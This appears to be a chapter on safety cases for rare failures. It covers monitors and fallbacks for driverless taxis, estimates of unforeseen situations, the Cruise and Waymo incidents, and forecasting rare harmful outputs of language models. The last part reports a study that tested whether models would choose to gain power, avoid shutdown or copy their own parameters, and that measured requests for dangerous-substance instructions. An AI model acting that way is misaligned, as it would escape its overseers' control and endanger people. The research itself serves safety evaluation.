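A monitor also has to raise the alarm in time. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested a monitor that detects when a model's predictions of other vehicles' movements stop being reliable. The monitor took 8.2 time steps to detect the change when it had advance information about what the change would look like, and 12.4 when it did not. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a taxi at 40 mph travels about 7.5 metres further during the longer delay, and the team has to add that distance to the safety envelope.

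Other monitors estimate how uncertain the system is and adjust its behaviour. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines evidence about a parking system's object detector with current light, fog and rain to calculate how far to trust the detector. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) compares each of the three colour channels in camera images of traffic signs with the training images. If any channel differs significantly at the 1% level, a simulated vehicle in a convoy can switch to a simpler form of cruise control. Even if the test worked exactly as intended, it would reject 1% to 3% of images like those used in training. Neither paper measures how many crashes its method would prevent on real roads.

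*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) comes closer to what a safety case needs, because it limits the monitor's miss rate among actual failures:

**P(missed alarm) ≤ δ + 1/(N + 1) + D**

Here *δ* is the miss rate the designers aim for, *N* is the number of recorded failures they used to set the alarm threshold, and *D* measures how much failures in service differ from the recorded ones. With 99 recorded failures and a target of 9%, if *D* is zero the bound is 10%, which is exactly what the taxi needs. If *D* is 0.2, the bound rises to 30%, and the taxi could have 3 uncaught failures per 1,000 encounters. The team can't measure *D* for conditions it has not yet met, so it has to argue that failures in those conditions will resemble the ones it recorded.

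### False alarms

A more sensitive monitor could catch more failures, but every needless stop carries a risk. On 12 May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled violently. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign that the aircraft's data system had failed. The resulting automatic reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had not allowed for an aircraft really rolling that fast.

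Needless stops can easily outnumber useful ones. Suppose the taxi's monitor makes ten checks per second and raises one false alarm per million checks. At an average of 25 mph, it causes one needless stop about every 700 miles. The taxis meet someone lying in the lane once per million miles, and the driving system fails in 1 of 100 of these encounters, so the monitor needs to stop a taxi for this reason only once per 100 million miles.

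Over a billion miles, the monitor would then catch nine of ten such failures and cause 1.4 million needless stops. If one needless stop in 100,000 led to a death, perhaps because a motorcyclist hit the taxi from behind, these stops would kill 14 people, which exceeds the limit of ten for the whole service. The monitor might still be worthwhile because it would also catch other kinds of failure, but the team has to include the deaths it causes in the harm rate.

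For this reason, Littlewood and Rushby assess false alarms separately. They suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of the monitor being imperfect may be low enough for missed failures. For false alarms with serious consequences, the chance may have to be as low as 1 in a million, unless tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise one.

Current monitors have trouble meeting such demands. The trained predictor's 5% false alarm rate would mean a false alarm every two seconds, on average, for a camera that takes ten images per second. Terrosi and colleagues recorded needless alerts in 0.4% to 1% of time steps, or about one every 10 to 25 seconds if each step with an alert counts as one alert. The alerts did not brake the car, so the results leave out any crashes that needless braking would have caused. When *RAPT* (2026) limited false alarms to 0.5% of runs in tests of monitors for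 humanoid robots, several monitors that had seemed reasonably good overall struggled to detect abnormal behaviour. The taxi team should therefore set the tolerable false alarm rate first, then compare how many failures each monitor catches at that rate.

Filtering out false alarms can also suppress genuine ones. The A340 that ran short of fuel in two tanks had a separate fuel-level monitor, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. One of the main computers still counted as healthy, so the crew was not warned. If the taxi team requires two alarms in a row before braking, it should test whether that rule suppresses genuine alarms, and add the extra delay to the envelope.

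### Where and when the taxi stops

A reactor has a clear safe state because operators can shut it down and leave it off, but a driverless taxi that stops in a freeway lane or on a railway crossing may be in more danger than it was while moving. Fallbacks that are better than stopping in place also need more of the system to be working.

| Fallback | What has to work | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
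| Slow down and continue | Nearly the whole driving system | The taxi may fail again, though at a lower speed |
| Pull over | Steering, brakes, and sensing ahead, beside and behind | A collision while changing lanes |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes and warning lights | A collision from behind, or a blocked road |

If the monitor reports that the cameras are unreliable, the taxi can't depend on the same cameras to find a gap in the next lane. The team could give the fallback its own sensors, or have the driving system keep an escape path up to date while everything still works. Otherwise the taxi has to stop in its lane, and the ODD should exclude roads where that is too dangerous.

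The fallback needs a share of the failure budget too. Suppose it fails to prevent an impact in 1 of 20 cases where the monitor correctly raises the alarm. Together with the failures the monitor misses, 14.5% of the driving system's failures would end in an impact. If every impact is counted as a death, the rate would be 1.45 deaths per 1,000 encounters, above the limit.

These figures describe a single taxi, but a shared cause can stop many at once. At the rate in the example, a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 200 miles a day would make about 12 needless stops an hour. If a member of staff needs five minutes to get a taxi moving again, ten people can handle that easily. But if fog triggers the monitors of 300 taxis within a few minutes, the same ten people need two and a half hours to get them all moving. Meanwhile, the stopped taxis may block streets that ambulances and fire engines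 need.

The safety case therefore needs a limit on simultaneous stops as well as on stops per mile. The operator can withdraw taxis before fog arrives, spread them across districts, and design the fallback so that taxis leave main roads whenever they safely can. It can also rehearse a mass stop in simulation, using the number of staff who would be on duty. A more sensitive fog monitor may protect each taxi's passengers better, but it will also stop more taxis at once.

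## Situations nobody foresaw, before release and in service

The taxi team could set a budget for the hazard of a person lying in the lane, simulate it and build a monitor for it because someone had listed it. The service's harm rate also includes harm from situations nobody listed, so the team needs evidence about these too.

### Searching for hazards before release

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is not good enough for the situation. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard sorts scenarios into four classes, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), engineers first specify the system and its ODD, then look for weaknesses in the design and conditions that trigger them, and then test the hazardous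 scenarios they know. They then search for unknown hazardous scenarios, and continue searching after release.

The search usually starts with a hazard analysis. The taxi team asks how each of the car's actions could go wrong. Braking, for example, can come too late, too hard, without cause or not at all, and the car can release the brakes too soon. For each failure, the team asks what conditions could cause it and who could get hurt. The method makes people consider failures they would otherwise skip, but the answers still come from their own knowledge.

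Koopman, Kane and Black distinguish two kinds of unusual situation in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*. A corner case combines ordinary conditions, such as ice, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the road. A computer can list such combinations, although ten conditions with four values each give about a million. An edge case needs special attention from the designers. It may involve something nobody listed, such as a unique road sign, or something a person would barely notice, such as a light haze that blinds the detector.

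Records of human driving help to list the situations a system may meet, but they leave out those that people avoid without thinking. Koopman, Kane and Black imagine an emergency braking system that works badly in tight curves. If drivers habitually slow down there, crash records will not show the problem, but it will appear when a driverless car takes the same curves faster.

### Coverage of a catalogue

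A scenario catalogue groups the situations the team knows about into types, and a coverage measure gives the share of them that the data or tests include. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) applied several such measures to drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in, and labelled them with 18 tags, such as "truck" or "decelerating".

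Every tag appeared at least ten times in every category, so coverage by that measure was 100%. Yet for about 25% of the driving time, the recordings matched none of the ten categories, mostly because there was no vehicle ahead. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise coverage of driving time to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues point out that replacing all the categories with "driving on a motorway" and "driving on other roads" would do the same, although a catalogue with only these two categories would be useless for choosing tests.

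Full coverage means that the team has examples of everything in its catalogue, but it is no evidence about what the catalogue omits, however long the catalogue is. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage against 95 types of conflict from a large study of human driving, which makes gaps in a dataset easy to see. But a driverless car can get into trouble in ways that human drivers seldom do. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA wants to define and test "behavioral competencies". Objective tests would show a manufacturer whether its car meets the requirements, but not whether the requirements include everything the car will encounter.

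ISO 21448 calls for statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose the taxi service logs every event in which a taxi had to react to something unusual, and sorts the events by type. It wants to know the chance that the next event will be of a new type.

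If a type has probability *p*, the chance that it is missing from *n* independent events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that it then comes next is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adding this up over all types gives:

**P(next event is of a new type) = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ**

The team cannot calculate this sum because it does not know the probabilities, least of all those of types it has never seen. It can, however, count the types it has seen exactly once. For this to happen, a type must turn up in one of the *n* events and stay away from the other *n* − 1, which has probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types seen once. Dividing that number by *n* leaves Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the first sum with *n* − 1 events instead of *n*. When *n* is large, one event makes almost no difference:

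**P(next event is of a new type) ≈ types seen exactly once / number of events**

*Forking* (2026), a paper about language models, gives the exact version of this identity. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. *STADS* (2018) uses it in software testing to estimate the chance that the next randomly generated input will make a program do something new.

If the taxi service has logged 10,000 events and 40 types appear exactly once, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 0.4%, or 1 in 250. At one event per 1,000 miles, a new type turns up about every 250,000 miles. A fleet that drives 17 million miles a month, as Waymo's did in 2026, would encounter about 68 new types in the following month.

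The estimate has a margin of error. If another 20 types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.22% to 0.58%, or one new type every 170,000 to 440,000 miles. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) notes that the estimate needs no assumption about how the probabilities are distributed, but varies a lot when the sample is small. A team with 20 events and no type seen exactly once would get an estimate of zero, which is too optimistic.

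The events also have to come from the same conditions as future driving. *Forking* tests this kind of prediction on word sequences by comparing it with text that was set aside. The estimate from the training text alone was between 86% and 94% of the true rate of new sequences, which is close but always too low, and so optimistic. The taxi service's estimate could be much less accurate if the service moved to a city with snow, or if it collected its events in summer.

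### From new situations to harm

Most new types of situation are harmless. For example, a taxi that has never seen a camel on a trailer can still follow the trailer. The team therefore needs to combine the rate of new types with the chance that a taxi handles one badly.

Suppose the team has reserved a tenth of its risk budget for unlisted situations, which allows them to cause one fatal collision per billion miles. At one new type of situation per 250,000 miles, the taxis would meet 4,000 new types in a billion miles, so at most one in 4,000 first encounters may be fatal. The team has some data on this, because every type in its log was new once. If the log contains 300 types and none of the first encounters was fatal, the upper bound on the proportion that are fatal is about 1 in 100, which is 40 times the allowed level.

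More logging would help only slowly. The rest of the safety argument has to rely on responses that work without identifying an object, such as slowing down for anything large in the lane, and on monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs.

### How the definition of a type changes the answer

The team can get almost any result from the same log by changing what counts as a type.

| How the team sorts 10,000 events (hypothetical) | Types | Seen exactly once | Chance that the next event is new |
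|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of road user | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Road user, position and movement | 300 | 40 | 0.4% |
| All of these, plus clothing, light and weather | 4,000 | 2,500 | 25% |

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues found a similar effect in real data in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025). They used a neural network to sort three-second motorway scenes into types, then calculated how many scenes a dataset needs for 95% confidence that it contains every known type and one hypothetical new type. If the new type makes up one scene in 1,000, the dataset needs about 3,900 scenes when they are sorted into 64 types, but about 36,000 when they are sorted into 253. Their 9,841 training scenes were therefore more than enough for 64 types, but little more than a quarter of the number needed for 253.

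Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the number of types, and they call their figures approximate because they ran far fewer simulations than the method requires. The calculation also adds only one unknown type. About 3,000 scenes give a 95% chance of including any one type that makes up one scene in 1,000. If there were 50 such types, the chance of including them all would be only 8%.

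A sensible rule is to put two events in the same type only if the taxi needs the same abilities and the same response for both. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* contrasts two scenes. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, and the car should stop, let them cross and drive on. In the other, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a pole, and the car should wait until the worker turns it round. A catalogue built from objects would count these as one type because both contain a person, a pole and a stop sign.

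The team should settle its definitions before it starts counting, have a second person label a sample independently, and report the estimate at more than one level of detail. People should also review random stretches of ordinary driving for events that the software did not log.

### Why a long tail resists testing and fixing

A long or heavy tail means that a large share of the risk comes from a huge number of types of surprise, each very rare. Three hypothetical fleets show how much this matters. Each can expect 40 dangerous surprises in 10 million miles, and its engineers perfectly fix every type they find.

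| Types of surprise that exist | Each occurs once per | Types found | Seen exactly once | Miles per surprise after the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 million miles | 10 | 1 | 14 million |
| 100 | 25 million miles | 33 | 27 | 370,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 billion miles | 40 | 40 | 250,000 |

If there are only ten types of surprise, engineers who have repaired every one they met have nearly finished, but if there are 10,000 types, the same repairs have hardly made the fleet safer. Engineers can tell these cases apart by counting the types seen exactly once. If nearly every surprise is the only one of its type, they should expect many more, however quickly they repair them.

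*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues from this that driving, failing and fixing might never make a car acceptably safe, and that cars would also need to detect when something is new to them. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* suggests why the tail might be so long. For a system with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a problem, the paper counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places for problems to occur. That figure counts each group of six many times, in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion different groups, which is still far more than anyone could repair one at a time.

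These arguments show that a long tail is plausible, but not how much harm it causes. Many rare situations have the same safe response, so a car that slows down early may handle thousands of them without a separate fix for each. Koopman also says that nobody needs to catch every edge case, only enough to make the remaining risk acceptable, but he thinks robotaxis are easily a decade away from that point. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is evidence against such a pessimistic view, at least for injuries on city streets. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, or about a rare event that affects hundreds of cars.

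### How practitioners decide that they have tested enough

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries for about an hour each, then grouped the answers by theme. The practitioners described 13 challenges in four areas.

| Area | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | Incomplete coverage; unrealistic generated scenarios; databases that are less varied than real traffic |
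| Simulation and deployment | Differences between simulation and reality; conditions for perception tests that are hard to reproduce; models that behave differently once installed in a vehicle |
| Running the tests | Unstable systems; failures that engineers cannot reproduce; logs that are hard to obtain; limited time and equipment |
| Judging the evidence | Unclear acceptance criteria; difficult safety arguments for learned systems; a lack of public, comparable benchmarks |

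The practitioners had ways to add scenarios, such as mining road data and generating new combinations with AI, but none reported an established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient. They judged this using requirements, coverage figures and mileage, along with engineering experience where the boundary was unclear. Two said that time and resources also affect how much they test. One described releasing a system in phases, each with a mileage target, while another stressed how hard it is to know how many miles are enough.

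The study's nine participants are too few to show how common any of this is. Seven were contacts of the research team, and none was based in the United States, where Waymo operates. The study is better evidence that experienced teams can lack a stopping rule than that every company lacks one. Still, a regulator who reads "100% scenario coverage" in a safety case has good reason to ask who wrote the list of scenarios and when anyone last added to it.

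### Release in stages

The search before release will miss some situations, so the safety case also needs evidence from the first months of service. Koopman, Kane and Black suggest arguing that the operator will notice near misses and fix their causes before a similar situation leads to serious harm. The taxi team can quantify this argument.

Suppose there is an unknown type of situation that the taxis meet once per 5 million miles and that kills someone in 1 of 100 encounters. The team notices the first encounter and needs a month to repair the software. During that month, a fleet that drives 1 million miles can expect 0.2 more encounters, while a fleet that drives 100 million can expect 20, with about a one in five chance that someone dies. Expanding slowly therefore gives the team time to react, provided that it recognises the near miss and the repair works.

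A stage also has to cover enough miles to reveal unforeseen situations. Three million miles give a 95% chance of meeting any one type of situation that occurs once per million miles, but only a 26% chance for a type that occurs once per 10 million. If a small fleet runs for a few weeks and reports no surprises, that is little evidence that no unforeseen situations remain.

This argument fails when many cars meet the same surprise at once. Koopman, Kane and Black mention Halloween costumes, extreme weather, clock changes and coordinated attacks on security flaws. If the taxis' detector fails on a popular costume, the fleet may encounter that costume hundreds of times in one evening, long before anyone can repair the software. The team should take a small fleet through a full year of holidays and weather before it expands, and have a way to withdraw all the cars quickly.

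### Thresholds that suspend a claim

During each stage, the team monitors measures that would change early if one of its assumptions were wrong. In advance, it sets a threshold for each measure and decides what will happen if the measure reaches it.

| Measure | Assumption it tests | Threshold (hypothetical) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New event types | One per 250,000 miles | 60 in 10 million miles | Stop expanding and review the budget for unlisted situations |
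| People lying in the lane | One encounter per million miles | 20 in 10 million miles | Restrict night service and recalculate the permitted failure probability |
| Return of a repaired failure | The repair removed the cause | One case | Suspend the claim and keep the cars out of that situation |
| Waiting time for remote help | Enough staff when many cars ask at once | Over a minute for 1 request in 100 | Withdraw cars from the affected district |

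If the first assumption is right, the team expects 40 new types in 10 million miles and would see 60 or more in only about one in 500 such periods, so the alarm is unlikely to be due to chance. If a repaired failure returns, one case is enough to show that the cause, or something very like it, is still there.

Setting thresholds in advance matters because people can nearly always find a reason to disregard an incident afterwards. Koopman, Kane and Black criticise arguments that discount every failure because engineers either could not reproduce it or have already patched it. Koopman adds that a potentially severe event is a safety problem even if nobody was hurt, since luck cannot be relied on to prevent harm as use of the system grows.

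### What an update makes the team show again

Because restarting the mileage count after every update is impractical, the team has to work out which evidence depends on the part that changed. If release 8 of the taxi software has a retrained person detector, the team can divide its evidence as follows:

- Evidence about the world carries over. This includes how often people lie in the lane and how often new event types appear, as long as the types describe the situation and not the car's behaviour.
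- Brake tests carry over if the brakes, the load and the control software are unchanged.
- The team has to repeat detection tests for every kind of clothing and lighting, including those that release 7 passed, because retraining can make a detector worse at something it did well.
- Simulated failure rates and the monitor's miss rate also need new measurements.
- For a failure that the update is meant to repair, the team needs places and variants that its engineers did not use to develop the repair.

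### Four incidents and the assumptions behind them

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and told NHTSA that the software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still.

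The incident undermined the assumption that pulling over after a collision reduces the risk, which holds for most collisions but not when someone is under the car. A hazard analysis that ends at the moment of impact will miss this danger. Analysts might have found it by asking, for every reason the car might have stopped, what happens if it releases its brakes too soon.

Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because about 3,000 of its cars could drive past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. Any catalogue of situations on American roads would include school buses, so the claim at fault was about the conditional failure probability. The aftermath also weakened the assumption that more training data will repair a known failure. Koopman cites a *Wired* report that a school district tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. He suspects that unwanted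 behaviour is hard to remove from systems that learn the whole driving task at once, but he calls this speculation.

Later that month, on 20 December, a power cut put out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars blocked streets. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the surge in requests delayed staff's replies and added to the congestion.

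Here the cars recognised the situation and had a reasonable response to it. The false assumption was that few enough requests for help would arrive at once for staff to answer them promptly. Repeated tests of one car at one dark junction could not have shown that this assumption was false. Koopman argues that robotaxis depend on remote staff for safety, and that companies should plan for such surges in requests, including ones they have not yet experienced, such as those after an earthquake or hurricane.

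The largest case of 2026 involved Waymo robotaxis driving into closed freeway lanes. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing entries into construction zones on 20 April, Neowin reports. The company restricted freeway driving in May, according to a statement in The Washington Times (2026), and recalled the software in June. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 entries by then. The cars returned to freeways after the June update.

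Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but a few days later three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing repeated entries despite the company's corrective actions, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

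These events undermined the claim that the June update had made the cars stay out of closed lanes. Under the taxi team's rule, the first entry in October would have suspended that claim and taken the cars off freeways again. Instead, they kept driving on freeways for weeks, until the regulator stepped in. None of the eleven autumn entries caused a collision, but eleven are too few to rule out a collision rate of nearly one in four, so they don't show that people working in the closed lanes are safe.

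The ban stays until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Eight entries into closures in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. If the cars drove as much on freeways as before and the entries were independent, Waymo would need two weeks without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 20 weeks to show that it had fallen to a tenth. But entries can come in groups. On 5 November, three cars drove into the same closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo would therefore need longer than these estimates, and it is better to count the closures that the cars have passed correctly than the days since the last mistake.

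## Rare outputs of language models and AI agents

Language models have the same problem as the taxi service on a larger scale, with requests in place of miles. Suppose a pharmacy chain tests an assistant for customers' questions about medicines, and it gives no dangerous advice in response to 3,000 test questions. The zero-failure bound still allows one dangerous answer per 1,000 questions, so if customers ask 10 million questions a month, they could receive 10,000 dangerous answers a month. The gap between testing and use is wider for general-purpose models. Test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of requests, while models in service process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

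Two models with similar scores on a safety benchmark can differ tenfold in their expected number of incidents in service, according to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026). The expected number also depends on what counts as a failure, for example, whether gibberish is included.

### Variation between requests and between samples

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software uses these probabilities to draw one at random. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one.

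As with cars, two different faults can produce the same average failure rate. Suppose one version of the pharmacy assistant always gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000, perhaps because the question uses an old brand name, and never fails otherwise. Another version has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time it answers any question. Asking a single question 30,000 times has a 95% chance of exposing the second fault but will almost certainly miss the first. Asking 30,000 different questions once each has a 95% chance of exposing whichever fault is present.

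### Why temperature zero does not fix the answer

A language model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, although developers often assume it won't because that setting removes the random draw. In a September 2025 experiment described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other eight as New York City.

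The outputs differed because the server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with the load. The software splits its sums among processor cores in the fastest way for that batch size, which can change the order in which numbers are added. As with driving software, a different order changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can alter which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

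Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, place more emphasis on parallel threads finishing in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab disputes that explanation for language models. Its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results. The cause affects the remedy, because making each calculation repeatable is not enough if the calculation changes with the batch size. When the Thinking Machines researchers made the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers about Feynman matched. In a separate speed test, the fix raised the processing time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

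A model's output can also vary with the hardware it runs on. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy on those problems was the same in every set-up, although small differences remained on other tests. Models that reason at length before answering varied most.

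Fixing the random seed does not remove the variation caused by rounding, because the seed controls only the deliberate random choice of tokens, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Rounding also shifts the token probabilities, so it may affect results above temperature zero as well, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests.

If a dangerous answer from the pharmacy assistant depends on a near-tie between two tokens, it might never appear in tests on a quiet server but appear on a busy evening. The developers can test under the loads they expect, or pay for repeatable serving both in tests and in service. Repeatable serving makes failures easier to investigate, but it won't fix an assistant that always fails on old brand names.

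### Early estimates of very small probabilities

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a very simple version of the problem. They tested methods for estimating how often a tiny model, run at temperature zero on random inputs, would output one particular token next. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were of eight kinds, such as fragments of code or strings of Spanish words. They ran more than 4 billion inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They then allowed each method only 65,536 model runs, too few to estimate such probabilities reliably by plain sampling.

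Two of the methods used importance sampling, which had to find inputs that produced the token. A third method recorded the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 records into more than 4 billion artificial ones without needing to find an input that produced the token, but it assumed that the two parts were independent.

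Importance sampling scored best. Many estimates were zero, which the scoring rule could not handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer could not make this adjustment in practice, because the true probabilities would be unknown. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods without it. The importance sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. A new method, which applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal values, was closer to the true probabilities on average, but its estimates varied more. Recombination beat the new method when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, and a safety case would usually have reason to prefer that scoring.

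These results cover tiny models and single tokens. Wu and Hilton call the setting unrealistic, since a developer could filter out a dangerous token, and the outputs people worry about are long answers or sequences of actions. Parulekar and Liu summarise more recent work by Angell and colleagues, which estimates how often one fixed request leads to a harmful full answer. It uses importance sampling from a version of the model steered towards unsafe answers.

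### Forecasting the worst requests

Jones and colleagues used full-sized Claude models to study what a small test could predict about a much larger number of requests. They first measured each request's elicitation probability, which is the share of sampled answers that show the unwanted behaviour. A request can have a small but measurable elicitation probability even if every answer seen so far was harmless. If the behaviour is one specific text, researchers can calculate this probability directly from the model's token probabilities, so they can measure a one-in-a-million probability without drawing a million samples.

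Most of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest values, and the more requests people send, the higher the highest value is likely to be. Let *Q(n)* be the elicitation probability that one request in *n* exceeds. Using extreme value theory, Jones and colleagues assume that for large *n*:

**−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−d)**

To find *C* and *d*, they convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). On that scale, the formula is a straight line in ln *n*. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

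Suppose the pharmacy's developers find that one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 1,000,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. In this simplified example, those two points are enough to draw the line, and each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *Q* by two-thirds.

| Number of questions | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
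| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

So even when no question in a test was likely to cause harm, the results can still lead to a forecast that, among a million questions, one will produce dangerous advice about once in every 15 times it is asked. The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the figure for 1,000 questions had been half as high, the last row would be 1 in 38, and if twice as high, 1 in 7.

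### How accurate the forecasts were

In one set of experiments, on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. In the other set, on misaligned actions, they generated 100,000 system prompts, which are the standing instructions a business gives a model to set it up as, for instance, a health assistant. They gave the model multiple-choice questions to see whether it would choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or move its own parameters elsewhere.

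The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 test requests to predict results for up to 1,000 times as many. The researchers measured the average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table shows them as factors. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

| Forecast | Average error, tail fit | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful sentence | 50 times | 250 times |
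| Share of requests above a set probability, harmful keyword | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence, from 1,000 test requests | 20 times | 320 times |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 times | 13,000 times |

The tail fit is clearly better than the baseline, but its average error, a factor of 50, is large. With an error of that size, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could correspond to a true probability of 1 in 20 or 1 in 50,000. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average in the table, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The tail fit underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

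A smaller experiment, closer to real use, sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a substance-specific keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but forecasts of whether any request would succeed more than half the time were right in only 75% of cases.

The method gives no confidence interval, so a safety case can use it as a warning but not as an upper bound. The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of request as the testers. If none of the 1,000 test questions used an old brand name, the ten highest scores will not reflect that fault, just as the taxis' near misses do not include pedestrians whom the detector never recognises. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion would require extrapolating across six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold that far but could not check.

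### SCARCE and the share of hostile users

Subset simulation works for the taxi because engineers can rank encounters by the gap between taxi and pedestrian. No such physical distance separates a refusal from a harmful answer, so *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-picked measurement with a score learned from labelled examples. It passes each answer through a judge model trained to recognise unsafe text and takes the judge's internal values. The score is the answer's position along the direction in which those values vary most. SCARCE uses these scores to set its intermediate thresholds, as subset simulation uses the gaps.

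A high score does not always mean a harmful answer, so SCARCE corrects the result:

**P(harmful) = P(high score) × precision / recall**

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that score high. If 1 answer in 10,000 scores high, 90% of high-scoring answers are harmful, and half of all harmful answers score high, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 1.8 in 10,000.

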